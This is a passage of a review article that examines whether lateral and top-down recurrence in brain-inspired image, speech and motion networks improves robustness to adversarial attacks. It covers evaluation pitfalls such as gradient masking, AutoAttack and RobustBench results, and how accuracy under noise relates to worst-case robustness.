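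Noise or dropout that stays on at test time makes the gradient differ from run to run, so the attacker has to average over many runs. One defense that Athalye and colleagues examined was a form of dropout, which its inventors had tested with a single gradient step. An iterative attack that averaged the gradient over ten runs at each step reduced the defended network's accuracy to zero at a perturbation budget of about 8/255. Noise can still provide real robustness, but a test that uses one random run per step can't show that it does.

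### Standard tests and tailored attacks

After 2018, most researchers who proposed defenses began testing them with adaptive attacks, which are designed for a particular defense. But in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) used existing techniques to defeat thirteen published defenses, almost all of which had already undergone adaptive tests. Many of those tests had reused an attack that worked on some other defense without fitting it to the new one. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

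Croce and Hein offer AutoAttack as a common minimal test and don't claim that it is the ultimate attack. It runs four attacks that need no tuning: two versions of PGD with automatic step sizes and different losses, an attack that searches for the smallest harmful perturbation, and a black-box attack called Square. They applied it to more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases, accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported, and for 13 models the drop was more than 10 percent.

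*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a public ranking based on AutoAttack. The attack can usually change each pixel by up to 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. RobustBench excludes networks that generally have zero gradients, contain random components or run an optimization loop while classifying, because no standard attack is reliable on them. A recurrent network with a fixed number of noise-free steps could qualify, but many models that imitate the brain more closely could not.

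The k-winners-take-all defense shows how competition between units can make the standard test overestimate robustness. It keeps only the most active units in each layer, much like the competition rule in O'Reilly and colleagues' model of object recognition. Small changes to the image abruptly change which units win, and this destroys the useful gradient information. The defense's originally reported accuracy under attack was 52.4 percent. AutoAttack lowered this to 18.5 percent, and repeating its black-box attack from 30 random starting points lowered it to 7.4 percent. AutoAttack now issues a warning when its black-box attack finds noticeably more errors than its white-box attacks.

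Defenses that repeat a computation at test time are closer to recurrent networks. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, retested nine of them and found that every original paper had overstated the robustness. The accuracy of one defense, which repeatedly adjusts the image before classifying it, fell from a reported 51 percent to 3.7 percent. Another lets activity evolve toward stable states, which was intended to absorb perturbations. Its accuracy fell from 57.8 to 52.2 percent, slightly below the 53.9 percent of the adversarially trained network it was added to.

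Recent work on standard networks has produced much smaller corrections. In *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (2026), Al-Najjar and Jelasity tested an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with several versions of AutoAttack's PGD. A version that used little compute left 70.3 percent accuracy, and one that used much more left 67.3 percent. Their improved version reached 67.4 percent with about as much compute as the first. The choice among good gradient attacks can thus change a standard network's measured accuracy by a few points, whereas an attack that doesn't fit an unusual network can produce an error of tens of points.

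Recurrent networks can also be compared with the models in these rankings. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analyzed 98 CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, published between 2018 and 2024. The most robust classified 75.3 percent of images correctly under AutoAttack at 8/255 and 93.6 percent without an attack. Robust models were usually less accurate on clean images than the same or a similar architecture without adversarial training, by an average of 7.6 percentage points. A recurrent network that gains robustness but loses accuracy on clean images may therefore show the same tradeoff as these models.

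### Are the standard attacks too strong?

In *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2022) argue that AutoAttack at 8/255 is "unrealistically strong". They trained a simple detector to recognize perturbed images from the strength of their coarse and fine patterns. AutoAttack fooled an ordinary CIFAR-10 network on every image, but at most 7 percent of the attacks also escaped the detector. Detection generally became easier at higher resolutions, so they doubt that results on small images carry over to practical systems. They worry that such a harsh benchmark could discourage useful defenses.

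This is a reasonable objection to using the benchmark to forecast real attacks. Croce and colleagues, who introduced RobustBench, caution that a good score does not guarantee safety in use. But a claim of worst-case robustness covers every perturbation within the budget, including those a detector could spot. Athalye and colleagues point out that a defender has to show that no attack can succeed, since an attacker needs only one success.

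The detector results don't establish security either. The detector was fixed, and the attackers made no attempt to evade it. Even so, two older attacks that look for the smallest harmful change got past it on roughly half of the CIFAR-10 images. If 8/255 seems too large for a particular purpose, researchers can test a smaller budget, but they still need a strong attack within it.

### A checklist for recurrent networks

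A report of adversarial robustness in a recurrent network is more convincing if it meets these conditions:

1. It states the budget and the accuracy on clean images, and it includes a feedforward network of similar size and training under equally strong attacks.
2. The attacks are iterative and use several losses and starting points. An image counts as correct only if the network withstands all of them.
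3. The attacks target the output that the network uses, including any averaging over time or rule for stopping early.
4. The gradient covers every time step, with a workaround for units that saturate or switch abruptly.
5. If the network is random at test time, the attacker averages over enough runs to get a stable gradient.
6. Black-box attacks, including perturbations computed on other networks, do no better than the white-box attack.
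7. Accuracy falls to zero as the budget grows.
8. Someone has designed an attack for this particular network and tried to break it.

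## Attack results for brain-inspired recurrent networks

LCANets provide the most direct test of lateral recurrence under attack. In these classifiers, the units of the first layer compete until their activity settles. Teti, Kenyon and colleagues (2022) found in *LCANets* that this competition improved accuracy on corrupted images but gave little protection against an attacker who knew the whole network. Other brain-inspired designs have better published results, but most were tested against weaker attacks or combined recurrence with other mechanisms, such as noise or top-down feedback.

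### How competition produces a sparse code

An LCANet starts with a sparse coding layer, which tries to describe an image with as few active features as possible. An ordinary convolutional network then classifies this description. Dibbo, Moore and colleagues (2023), in *LCANets++*, who later used the design for speech, write the layer's goal as

$$\min_{C}\;\tfrac12\,\|X-C\otimes\Phi\|_2^2+\lambda\|C\|_1.$$

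Here $X$ is the input, $\Phi$ is the set of learned features, and $C$ is the activity of the units, called the code. The product $C\otimes\Phi$ reconstructs the input from the active features. The first term penalizes reconstruction error, the second penalizes activity, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them.

The layer approaches this goal through the locally competitive algorithm (LCA), which gives LCANets their name:

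1. Each unit charges up in proportion to how well its feature matches the input.
2. A unit becomes active when its charge exceeds the threshold $\lambda$. Its activity is the amount by which the charge exceeds the threshold.
3. Each active unit inhibits the units with similar features. The inhibition grows with its own activity and with the similarity.
4. The charges keep changing until the activity settles.

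In symbols, with $u$ for the charge, $d$ for the match with the input, $a$ for the activity and $S$ for the similarity between features, the charge follows

$$\gamma\,\frac{du}{dt}=d-u-S*a+a,$$

where $\gamma$ sets the speed. The last term cancels the inhibition that a unit would otherwise apply to itself.

Suppose two units detect edges of slightly different orientations, their features have a similarity of 0.6, and the threshold is 0.1. An image that exactly matches the first feature drives the two units at 1 and 0.6. Without competition, both would be active, at 0.9 and 0.5. With competition, the first unit settles at 0.9 and inhibits the second by $0.6\times0.9=0.54$. The second unit's charge drops to 0.06, which is below the threshold, so only the matching feature stays in the code.

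This is a reason to expect some robustness, since a faint stray pattern may never push a unit above its threshold. Teti notes in slides about the work that earlier researchers used sparse coding to filter out adversarial perturbations, but computed those perturbations on standard networks, using little or no information about the sparse coding layer. Such a test shows only that the layer removes perturbations meant for a different network.

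Competition can also help an attacker. If both units in the example are active, a small perturbation that makes the image more like the first feature and less like the second changes the code by 1.58 times the perturbation's size. Without competition, the factor is 0.63. So competition exaggerates differences between similar features, and an attacker who knows the features can target those differences.

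### LCANets under attack

Teti and colleagues put LCA layers in front of residual networks and tested them on CIFAR-10 photographs and on short videos of human actions from UCF-101 and HMDB-51. They compared these LCANets with standard residual networks, adversarially trained ones, and networks with a different front end modeled on V1. The LCANets were about as accurate as the standard networks on clean input and significantly more accurate on corrupted images.

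Teti reports attack results on UCF-101. The first attack was a black-box method that uses the network's outputs on many slightly different inputs to find a harmful direction. LCANets were competitive with the other networks under this attack. The second attack was PGD with full access to the network, including the sparse coding layer, and LCANets were not robust to it.

The PGD result shows that the black-box test alone would have been misleading. Teti and colleagues note that their finding contradicts earlier hypotheses about sparse coding, which nobody had tested against an attacker with full knowledge of a sparse coding layer inside a convolutional network.

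The LCA front end helped more when combined with adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, adversarially trained networks with an LCA layer withstood both corruptions and attacks significantly better than those without one. This result is more sensitive to the quality of the attack. If the gradient through the competing units is slightly less useful to an attacker than the gradient through an ordinary convolution, the combined network will look more robust than it is. PGD broke the LCANets that had no adversarial training, so the gradient is at least usable. An attack designed for the combined network would show how much of the gain is real.

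### Competition in several layers

Dibbo and colleagues tried to fix the weakness by placing LCA layers at several depths, in a design called LCANet++. The networks had to distinguish recordings of the spoken words "yes", "no" and "stop". The plain network had two convolutional layers. The LCANet replaced only the first with an LCA layer, and the LCANet++ replaced both. The attacks changed the sound features that the network receives, not the recording itself. The table gives accuracy in percent, and $\varepsilon$ is the size of the change.

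| Change to the input | Plain network | LCANet | LCANet++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.6 | 93.9 | 95.0 |
| Gaussian noise, $\varepsilon=0.03$ | 86.3 | 92.5 | 92.7 |
| Black-box attack, $\varepsilon=0.03$ | 86.4 | 92.6 | 92.8 |
| FGSM, $\varepsilon=0.01$ | 43.9 | 26.1 | 67.9 |
| PGD, $\varepsilon=0.01$ | 38.2 | 2.8 | 58.8 |
| FGSM, $\varepsilon=0.03$ | 1.7 | 6.2 | 41.4 |
| PGD, $\varepsilon=0.03$ | 2.5 | 0.5 | 56.7 |

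The LCANet with lateral competition in one layer was more accurate than the plain network under noise but much less accurate under PGD at the smaller budget. Lateral competition therefore improved average-case robustness but reduced worst-case robustness. The higher accuracy under noise is partly explained by the LCANet's accuracy on clean input, which was already seven points above the plain network's.

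The LCANet++ results look much better, but they show two warning signs of gradient masking. At $\varepsilon=0.03$, the one-step attack, FGSM, caused more errors than PGD. Accuracy also almost stopped falling as the budget grew. Under FGSM it was 41.8 percent at $\varepsilon=0.016$ and 41.4 percent at $\varepsilon=0.03$, and under PGD it fell only from 58.8 to 56.7 percent between $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\varepsilon=0.03$. The experiment therefore supports only an upper limit of 41.4 percent on worst-case accuracy at $\varepsilon=0.03$. If the three words are equally common, a network that always gave the same answer would score 33 percent under any attack.

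For the black-box attack, Dibbo and colleagues used the target network's answers to build a substitute network, computed perturbations on the substitute and applied them to the target. These perturbations lowered accuracy no more than Gaussian noise at the same setting, even for the plain network, which a white-box attack defeated almost completely. The perturbations evidently did not transfer, so high accuracy under this attack is very weak evidence of robustness. Dibbo and colleagues also don't state how many steps PGD took.

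The benefit under noise was also smaller in a larger network. With loud background noise, at a signal-to-noise ratio of 15 decibels, competition in several layers raised the small network's accuracy from 69.2 to 76.8 percent. In an 18-layer residual network, it raised accuracy only from 84.7 to 85.3 percent. Dibbo and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to the larger network already being more robust.

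### Other sparse and competitive layers

Unlike studies in which sparse coding failed under white-box attack, *Sparse Coding Frontend for Robust Neural Networks* (2021) reports that its front end can be adjusted to approach the accuracy of adversarial training when each pixel may change by a limited amount, while also resisting perturbations limited by other norms. This second property could be useful because adversarial training protects best against the kind of perturbation used in training, whereas a front end need not favor one kind. In the paper's comparison networks, a white-box attack with a limit of 8/255 per pixel reduced an ordinary network's accuracy from 92.7 percent to zero and an adversarially trained network's from 79.4 to 43.3 percent. The adversarially trained network scored only 20.0 percent when the limit was instead on the sum of all pixel changes.

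This conflicts with the experience of Teti and colleagues, who describe their attacks as the first with full knowledge of a sparse coding layer in a convolutional network, so they evidently considered earlier tests incomplete. The two front ends differ, so both results could be right. But the conflict is a reason to retest the older defense against an attack that follows the sparse coding computation exactly.

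Gao reports gains from a related form of competition in much larger networks. In Gao's convolutional layer, which draws on predictive coding, each filter inhibits other filters' responses to the features it represents. Replacing the standard layers of residual networks with 50, 101 and 152 layers increased accuracy by 15.9, 20.0 and 20.9 percent under FGSM, and by 10.5, 14.7 and 15.0 percent under PGD.

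The advantage shrinks under the stronger attack, which suggests that part of the FGSM result came from the limits of a single step. Gao says the blocking makes filters more distinct as they learn, so the remaining gain may come from more varied features rather than from competition at test time. Freezing the learned features and then switching off the blocking would separate the two explanations.

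### Top-down feedback and dropout

*Sensory Robustness through Top-Down Feedback and Neural Stochasticity in Recurrent Vision Models* (Greco, D’Alessandro and colleagues, 2025) compares recurrent designs. All the networks have lateral connections, including the ones the paper calls feedforward, so the experiment can show what top-down feedback adds to lateral recurrence but not whether lateral recurrence itself helps.

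Each network has three convolutional layers and processes a CIFAR-10 image for ten time steps. In the version with feedback, the top layer's activity from the previous step returns to the first layer, where another convolution combines it with the incoming signal. The researchers widened the layers of the version without feedback so that both have about 1.6 million parameters. They trained each version with and without dropout, which silenced half of the units at random. They independently trained ten networks of each of the four kinds, more than in most such comparisons, which makes it less likely that a lucky starting point explains a difference.

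All four kinds of network reached about 70 percent accuracy on clean images. Without dropout, feedback did not help against Gaussian noise, and the networks with only lateral connections did better. With dropout, the order reversed, and networks with both feedback and dropout were the most accurate as the noise increased. The noise pattern changed at every time step, so a recurrent network could partly average it away.

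In the adversarial test, the image stayed the same across all ten steps. Networks with both feedback and dropout again did best as the perturbations grew. Even without dropout, feedback helped against the larger perturbations.

However, the attack was much weaker than its name suggests. Greco and colleagues trained a separate two-layer feedforward network, computed FGSM perturbations on it, and showed the resulting images to the recurrent networks. The attack therefore took only one step and used no gradients from the recurrent networks. Their methods section describes no PGD or other white-box attack.

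The results confirm that the attack is weak. With the largest perturbation, which changed each pixel by up to 0.05 of the brightness range (about 13/255), accuracy was still around 34 to 40 percent. A white-box attack with smaller perturbations reduces an ordinary network's accuracy to zero. Perturbations also tend to transfer best between similar networks, so adding feedback and dropout may protect a recurrent network from these particular images by making it less like the small feedforward network, without making it any harder to attack directly.

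To explain these results, Greco and colleagues estimated how many independent directions the first layer's activity varies in as the image changes. In networks with both feedback and dropout, adding the top-down signal reduced this number for clean, noisy and attacked images. Without dropout, it did so only for noisy images. They propose that dropout prevents the network from relying on particular units, while feedback keeps the whole population's activity within a compact range.

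This could explain better accuracy under noise, because random changes mostly fall outside the few directions that matter. It gives less reason to expect worst-case robustness, because an attacker needs only one direction that leads from one category to another. A compact representation must still contain such directions for the network to tell the categories apart.

A better test would be to run PGD on all four kinds of network, with the loss averaged over the steps or taken at the final one, to see whether the advantage persists. This would require few new tools, because the networks run for a fixed ten steps and their units have smooth responses, so an attacker can follow the gradient through the whole computation. Adding a fifth kind with neither lateral nor top-down connections would measure the contribution of lateral recurrence.

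### Front ends modeled on V1

Some of the most influential claims about brain-like robustness concern networks whose biological component is not recurrent. In *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness*, Dapello, Marques and colleagues (2020) placed a model of V1, called the VOneBlock, before a standard network. The VOneBlock passes the image through filters that respond to edges of particular orientations and widths, as V1 neurons do. They tested robustness using PGD with three ways of measuring the size of a perturbation, which is a much stronger test than a one-step attack.

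The VOneBlock front end can also precede a recurrent network, such as CORnet-S, a version of the CORnet model that Kar and colleagues compared with monkey recordings. CORnet-S has the same recurrence with and without the front end, so any difference in results is due to the front end. Measuring the effect of recurrence would require removing CORnet-S's loops while keeping the front end. Improvements from the front end therefore support the broader idea that imitating the visual system can help, but not the claim that recurrence helps.

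Piper, Oliveira and Marques (2025) extend this approach with Early Vision Networks, which combine the VOneBlock with a model of visual processing before the cortex. They say the earlier design improves overall robustness, but still consider standard networks vulnerable compared with biological vision.

*Integrating Non-Classical Receptive Fields of the Primary Visual Cortex into CNNs* (Mohammed, Bagheri and colleagues, 2025) describes another design, with a front end that imitates surround effects in V1. Lateral connections likely help produce these effects in the brain. The network filters the image for edges, adds noise, and then divides each response by a signal from its surroundings. An edge in the middle of a busy texture would therefore produce a weaker response than an isolated edge.

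They compared the new network with AlexNet, a 50-layer residual network and the original VOneBlock design, using CIFAR-10 and a 100-category subset of ImageNet. The attacks were PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for a small change that causes an error by jointly minimizing the size of the change and a penalty for correct answers. The new network did significantly better than the others under PGD on both datasets. They describe its performance under the Carlini-Wagner attack as relatively strong, and it outperformed every other network on the ImageNet subset at the attack's stronger settings.

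Two features of this test weaken the case for worst-case robustness. The network adds noise, but the paper doesn't report whether the attack averaged the gradient over several runs. The advantage was also clearer under PGD than under the Carlini-Wagner attack, which uses a different loss. A defense that mainly disrupts the gradient of the usual loss could produce this pattern. The short paper gives no accuracies, perturbation budgets or step counts, so readers can't compare its results with those of adversarial training.

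The design also leaves open whether recurrence matters. The surrounding signal comes from a fixed, bell-shaped filter, and the paper describes no repeated updates. A feedforward layer can apply such a filter and divide by the result, so if the robustness is real, imitating what lateral connections do in V1 may be enough without recurrence. Removing the noise and the division separately would show which is responsible for the robustness.

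### Networks that settle through feedback

In *How Robust Are Energy-Based Models Trained With Equilibrium Propagation?*, Mansingh, Kucer and colleagues (2024) studied recurrent networks in which each layer sends feedback to the one before it. An energy-based network assigns a number, called its energy, to every possible pattern of activity. Given an image, the network settles toward a low-energy pattern and then reads out the category. They expected this settling to make the network naturally robust, much as an attractor pulls in nearby patterns.

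They tested such networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 categories, using white-box attacks and black-box attacks that query the network. They report that the networks were more robust than transformers and about as robust as adversarially trained ones, without adversarial training or a loss of accuracy on clean images. They also report comparable robustness to natural corruptions.

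If this holds up, it would be the strongest evidence in this literature that recurrent settling can protect a network. But deep equilibrium models also settle, and settling did not protect the ones without adversarial training that Yang and colleagues tested. One model also appeared more robust than it was because the attack was based on the false assumption that its activity had settled, and the same mistake is possible with an energy-based network. The two designs have different connections and training, so one result doesn't refute the other. But the deep equilibrium results mean that energy-based networks need to be tested with an attack built specifically for them before their robustness is treated as established.

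"As robust as adversarial training" means little without the perturbation budget, the attack and the particular adversarially trained network used for comparison. The phrase could describe the 43.3 percent accuracy at 8/255 in the 2021 sparse coding paper, or the much higher accuracy of the best models in RobustBench.

Networks with predictive feedback belong to the same broad family. The top-down path in the network by Huang and colleagues approximates Bayesian inference, while each layer in Predify corrects its activity using predictions from the layer above. In *On the role of feedback in image recognition under noise*, Alamia and colleagues (2022) use predictive feedback to study when top-down connections are useful, mainly for noisy images. These designs may help under noise because a model of what clean images look like can remove changes that don't fit it. But an attacker with full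 access can include the feedback in the gradient and look for a perturbation that fits the internal model.

### More recurrent steps in motion networks

Changing the number of recurrent steps is another way to test recurrence, because it leaves the weights unchanged. *Measuring Robustness and Efficiency in a Connectome-Constrained Fly Visual System Model* includes such a test, along with attacks on a detailed model of fly vision. The task is to predict whether an approaching object will hit the observer. The attack changes the object's surface texture in a simulated three-dimensional scene, so the perturbation moves and grows with the object.

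One of the networks, RAFT, estimates how each part of an image moves from one frame to the next. It refines this estimate by repeatedly updating an internal state, using the same two frames each time. The researchers stopped it after 1, 6 or 12 refinements and trained a separate classifier on the network's activity at each stopping point to give the final answer. They did the same with hexRAFT, a variant that samples the scene at 721 points arranged like those in the fly model.

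Their PGD attack took 100 steps with an adjustable step size and two random starts. They ran it 15 times at each of five budgets and averaged accuracy over the range of budgets:

$$\mathcal R=\frac{1}{x_{\max}-x_{\min}}\int_{x_{\min}}^{x_{\max}}\mathrm{Acc}(x)\,dx$$

Here $\mathrm{Acc}(x)$ is the accuracy with a perturbation of size $x$. A network that was always right up to the middle of the range and always wrong beyond it would score 0.5. The table gives the scores for budgets that limit the total size of the perturbation ($L_2$) and for budgets that limit the largest single change ($L_\infty$).

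| Refinements | RAFT, $L_2$ | RAFT, $L_\infty$ | hexRAFT, $L_2$ | hexRAFT, $L_\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.625 | 0.674 | 0.531 | 0.631 |
| 6 | 0.657 | 0.703 | 0.516 | 0.651 |
| 12 | 0.766 | 0.793 | 0.524 | 0.632 |

Extra refinement clearly raised RAFT's scores under white-box attack, with most of the gain between 6 and 12 refinements. It made no consistent difference in hexRAFT. The experiment can't show why the results differed, because the two kinds of network had different input and training, and there was only one trained network of each. But it does rule out the claim that more recurrent steps always make a network more robust.

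A further problem with the RAFT result is that extra refinement did not help against perturbations transferred from other networks, or against a black-box attack that estimates the gradient from random trial changes. With 12 refinements and an $L_\infty$ budget, RAFT scored 0.793 under the white-box attack but only 0.741 under transferred perturbations. This suggests that the white-box attack did not find the most harmful textures. Following the gradient through 12 updates is harder than following it through one, and this alone could make extra refinement appear to help only under white-box attack.

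A second gradient-based method, the Carlini-Wagner attack, also succeeded less often as the number of refinements grew. This makes it less likely that a badly chosen PGD setting explains the gain, but both methods depend on the same long gradient. Combining white-box and transferred attacks image by image would give a fairer score. However, twelve refinements took about three times as much computation as one and made RAFT more vulnerable to fog and to small random shifts of the picture.

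### The model of the fly

The fly model, FlyNet, has 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections taken from a map of a fruit fly's visual system. Training adjusted only 734 parameters, such as how quickly each type of neuron responds. It has few recurrent connections and updates its state once per video frame, rather than repeatedly refining its answer for each frame.

FlyNet withstood common video corruptions such as flicker and noise very well, but it did not withstand optimized textures. Under PGD with an $L_2$ budget it scored 0.379, close to the 0.385 of a feedforward network that sees two frames at a time. A model with the same neuron types but freely learned, denser connections scored 0.537. Pruning that model to FlyNet's number of connections and training it a little further raised its score to 0.616. So neither a realistic wiring diagram nor more connections made these networks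 reliably robust.

The researchers also found that the attack exploits a comparison made by fly motion detectors, between the light at one point and the light at a neighboring point a moment later. This comparison normally indicates expansion when an object approaches, but adversarial textures reversed it in FlyNet's input. The same reversal occurs in an illusion called reverse-phi, in which the contrast of a moving pattern flips between frames and flies and people see motion in the wrong direction. When the researchers optimized a texture to reverse the comparison without using the network, FlyNet's estimated probability of a collision fell to about 0.3. The estimate stayed above 0.8 when they strengthened the comparison instead.

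Unfamiliar textures could have caused the failure, so the researchers also looked for the smallest further change that restored the correct answer. The restored textures were just as unlike the training textures, yet FlyNet classified the approach correctly and recovered the object's position and speed, which showed that the attack had specifically disrupted the motion signal.

This gives one reason why brain-like structure doesn't guarantee worst-case robustness. A computation that works well in natural scenes can fail predictably, and a model that copies the circuit also copies the failure. The researchers didn't show adversarial textures to real flies, so it remains a prediction that the flies would misjudge the approach in the same way.

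### What survives a strong attack

The table below lists each claim with the strongest test used to support it. It includes two results from earlier sections, one on KerCNNs, which compute lateral weights from the network's own filters, and one on deep equilibrium models.

| Network | Recurrence or other addition | Attack | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| LCANet, images and video | Lateral competition in the first layer | PGD with full knowledge | Better accuracy on corrupted images; robustness to attack only with adversarial training |
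| LCANet, speech | The same | PGD, $\varepsilon=0.03$ | 0.5 percent accuracy |
| LCANet++, speech | Lateral competition in several layers | FGSM and PGD, $\varepsilon=0.03$ | At most 41.4 percent, with signs of gradient masking |
| KerCNN | Lateral weights computed from the filters | FGSM on handwritten digits | A gain against one-step perturbations |
| Greco and colleagues' networks | Top-down feedback added to lateral connections, with dropout | One-step perturbations from another network | A gain against transferred perturbations |
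| VOneBlock networks | V1-like filters | PGD | A gain that doesn't come from recurrence |
| Surround network by Mohammed and colleagues | Division by surrounding activity, plus noise | PGD and Carlini-Wagner | A lead over similar networks, of unstated size |
| Energy-based networks | Feedback between layers until activity settles | White-box and black-box | Reported parity with adversarial training, pending an attack tailored to settling |
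| Deep equilibrium models, ordinary training | One layer repeated until activity settles | PGD | Zero accuracy |
| RAFT and hexRAFT | More refinement steps | PGD, 100 steps | A gain in RAFT under white-box attacks only, and none in hexRAFT |

The best-supported benefit of lateral connections under attack is the one Teti and colleagues found after adding competition to adversarially trained networks. Most of the robustness of those networks comes from adversarial training, as it does in deep equilibrium models.

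Greco and colleagues' recurrent networks are much less accurate under attack than the best adversarially trained models. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's list is 75.3 percent accurate under AutoAttack at 8/255, while the recurrent networks are only about 70 percent accurate without an attack. The recurrent networks are far smaller, so the difference doesn't show that recurrence is harmful.

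## Whether accuracy on degraded images predicts accuracy under attack

Good results on noise and occlusion are only weak evidence that recurrent networks can withstand attacks. Accuracy under random noise is mathematically linked to worst-case robustness, but the link is too weak for typical gains in noise accuracy to bring useful protection. The LCANet that Dibbo and colleagues trained on speech, for example, was more accurate than a plain network under noise but less accurate under PGD. For other degradations, experiments have found no dependable link.

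### Noise errors and distance in a linear classifier

Suppose a linear classifier with weights $w$ labels an image "dog" if the margin $m(x)=w\cdot x+b$ is positive and "cat" if it is negative. The boundary between the two labels is flat, and a photograph of a dog lies at a distance $D=m(x)/\|w\|_2$ from it. Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ on every value changes the margin by a random amount with standard deviation $\sigma\|w\|_2$. The error rate $\mu$ under noise is therefore

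$$\mu=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{D}{\sigma}\right),\qquad\text{so}\qquad D=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve.

A color photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 brightness values, each between 0 and 1. If noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per value causes errors 1 percent of the time, the boundary is $0.1\times2.33\approx0.23$ away. The noise has a typical length of $0.1\times\sqrt{150{,}528}\approx39$, about 167 times that distance. Most noise patterns still leave the label unchanged, because almost all of their length runs parallel to the boundary.

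An attacker can put the whole change into the one direction that lowers the margin. If all the weights have the same size, the attacker needs to change each value by only $0.23/388\approx0.0006$, or about 0.15 of one brightness level on a 0 to 255 scale. The common budget of 8/255 is more than 50 times larger.

The table shows how slowly the boundary recedes as noise accuracy improves. The last column assumes weights of equal size.

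| Error rate with noise of 0.1 | Distance to the boundary | Change per value that crosses it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 0.13 | 0.08 levels |
| 1 percent | 0.23 | 0.15 levels |
| 0.1 percent | 0.31 | 0.20 levels |
| One in a million | 0.48 | 0.31 levels |
| One in a billion | 0.60 | 0.39 levels |

This classifier would need a boundary more than 12 units away to withstand a change of 8 levels in every value. Its error rate under the same noise would then be below $10^{-3000}$, too low for any experiment with random noise to confirm.

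Accuracy under noise also doesn't determine how much an attacker has to change each value. A classifier that put equal weights on only 1 percent of the values and ignored the rest could have the same error rate under noise and the same distance to the boundary, but the attacker would have to change each of those values by about 1.5 levels, ten times as much as before. Two classifiers that do equally well under noise can therefore differ greatly under an attack that limits the change per value.

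### From flat boundaries to real networks

Neural networks have curved boundaries, so the linear formula may not apply to them. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved in *Robustness of classifiers* that a similar rule holds if the boundary is flat enough. For an image with $d$ values, a change in a random direction typically has to be about $\sqrt d$ times as large as the smallest change that alters the label, or about 388 times as large for the photograph above.

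Fawzi and colleagues also considered an attacker who can combine only $m$ randomly chosen directions out of $d$. On average, these capture a fraction $m/d$ of the squared length of the most harmful direction, so the attacker has to move the image $\sqrt{d/m}$ times the distance to the nearest boundary. With 1 percent of the directions, the factor is only 10. A perturbation can therefore be mostly random and still be too small to notice. They changed a network's label for a picture by adding faint copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016".

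The proof requires low curvature, which they measure by fitting the largest possible ball against the boundary on either side. With 1 percent of the directions, the ball's radius must be at least about 500 times the distance from the image to the boundary. This is hard to check for a large network, so they tested the prediction on four networks, using 1,000 images for each. The measured distances averaged between 1.00 and 1.10 times the predicted ones, with $m$ as small as a hundredth of $d$. The boundaries of these networks seem to be nearly flat close to typical images.

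In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) used networks' errors on noisy images to predict how close adversarial examples should be. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network misclassified 1 percent of noisy copies, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. For most CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images, the distance to that error was close to the prediction for a linear decision boundary. The largest departure came from an adversarially trained network, whose errors were farther away than predicted from its accuracy on noisy images.

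The prediction can still miss the nearest error for a particular image. At a noise level of 0.08, an ImageNet network mislabeled a panda as a miniature poodle 0.1 percent of the time. The linear formula predicts that the nearest "poodle" error is at a distance of 0.246, and PGD found one at 0.189. But when the attack allowed any wrong label, it found an "indri" (a kind of lemur) error at only 0.024.

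Ford and colleagues also apply a theorem that needs no assumption about the shape of the boundary. If noise causes errors at a rate $\mu$ below one half, then

$$\text{median distance from a noisy image to the nearest error}\;\le\;-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

A flat boundary reaches this limit exactly, and every other shape does worse. So a network that makes errors under noise must have adversarial examples close to most noisy images. The theorem applies to noisy versions of an image, not to the clean original. Its converse doesn't hold, because a thin sliver of the region where the network errs could come very close to an image and random noise would still almost never land in it.

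High accuracy on noisy images is necessary but not sufficient for a large worst-case distance around those images. Even with very strong noise of 0.6, the error rate must be below $10^{-15}$ before the worst-case distance can exceed 5. Current training falls far short of this. A CIFAR-10 network that Ford and colleagues trained and tested with noise of 0.15 reached 99.9 percent accuracy on its training images but only 77.5 percent on new ones.

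The same formula can be used to estimate roughly how much protection against attack the noise results for lateral recurrence imply. On very noisy digits, Spoerer and colleagues' network BL had an error rate of 11.5 percent, compared with 17.4 percent for its feedforward control, B-K. If both were linear classifiers and all digits were equally hard, BL's boundary would be about 28 percent farther from the digits than B-K's. That difference is real, but it is far too small to protect a network whose boundary an attacker can reach with a change of a fraction of a brightness level.

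*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives another reason why accuracy on degraded images may not predict accuracy under attack. It shows that, for some classes of problems, a classifier can withstand all but a tiny fraction of perturbations with no more training data than ordinary learning needs and almost no loss of accuracy. Withstanding every perturbation can require arbitrarily more data. A training method can therefore produce a classifier that withstands most perturbations while making little progress toward withstanding all of them.

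### Training for one kind of robustness and testing the other

If a single property made a network robust to both degraded images and adversarial attacks, training for either kind of robustness should improve the other. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici tested this in both directions in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019). They trained 18-layer residual networks to classify photographs as birds, dogs, insects, primates or fish, and scored each network by its accuracy on altered images divided by its accuracy on clean ones.

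One network was trained on ten kinds of degradation: noise, blur, occlusion, interference patterns, rotation, translation, flipping, and changes in contrast, brightness and color. It scored 0.97 on average on these degradations, compared with 0.85 for an ordinary network. But under a white-box PGD attack it scored 0.01, and the ordinary network scored 0.00. Perturbations computed on a different network also fooled the two about equally often.

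Training another network on PGD examples raised its score under PGD to 0.42 but left its average score on the ten degradations unchanged at 0.85. Laugros and colleagues conclude that robustness to degradations and robustness to attack are independent. They reached the same conclusion from experiments with a 50-layer network.

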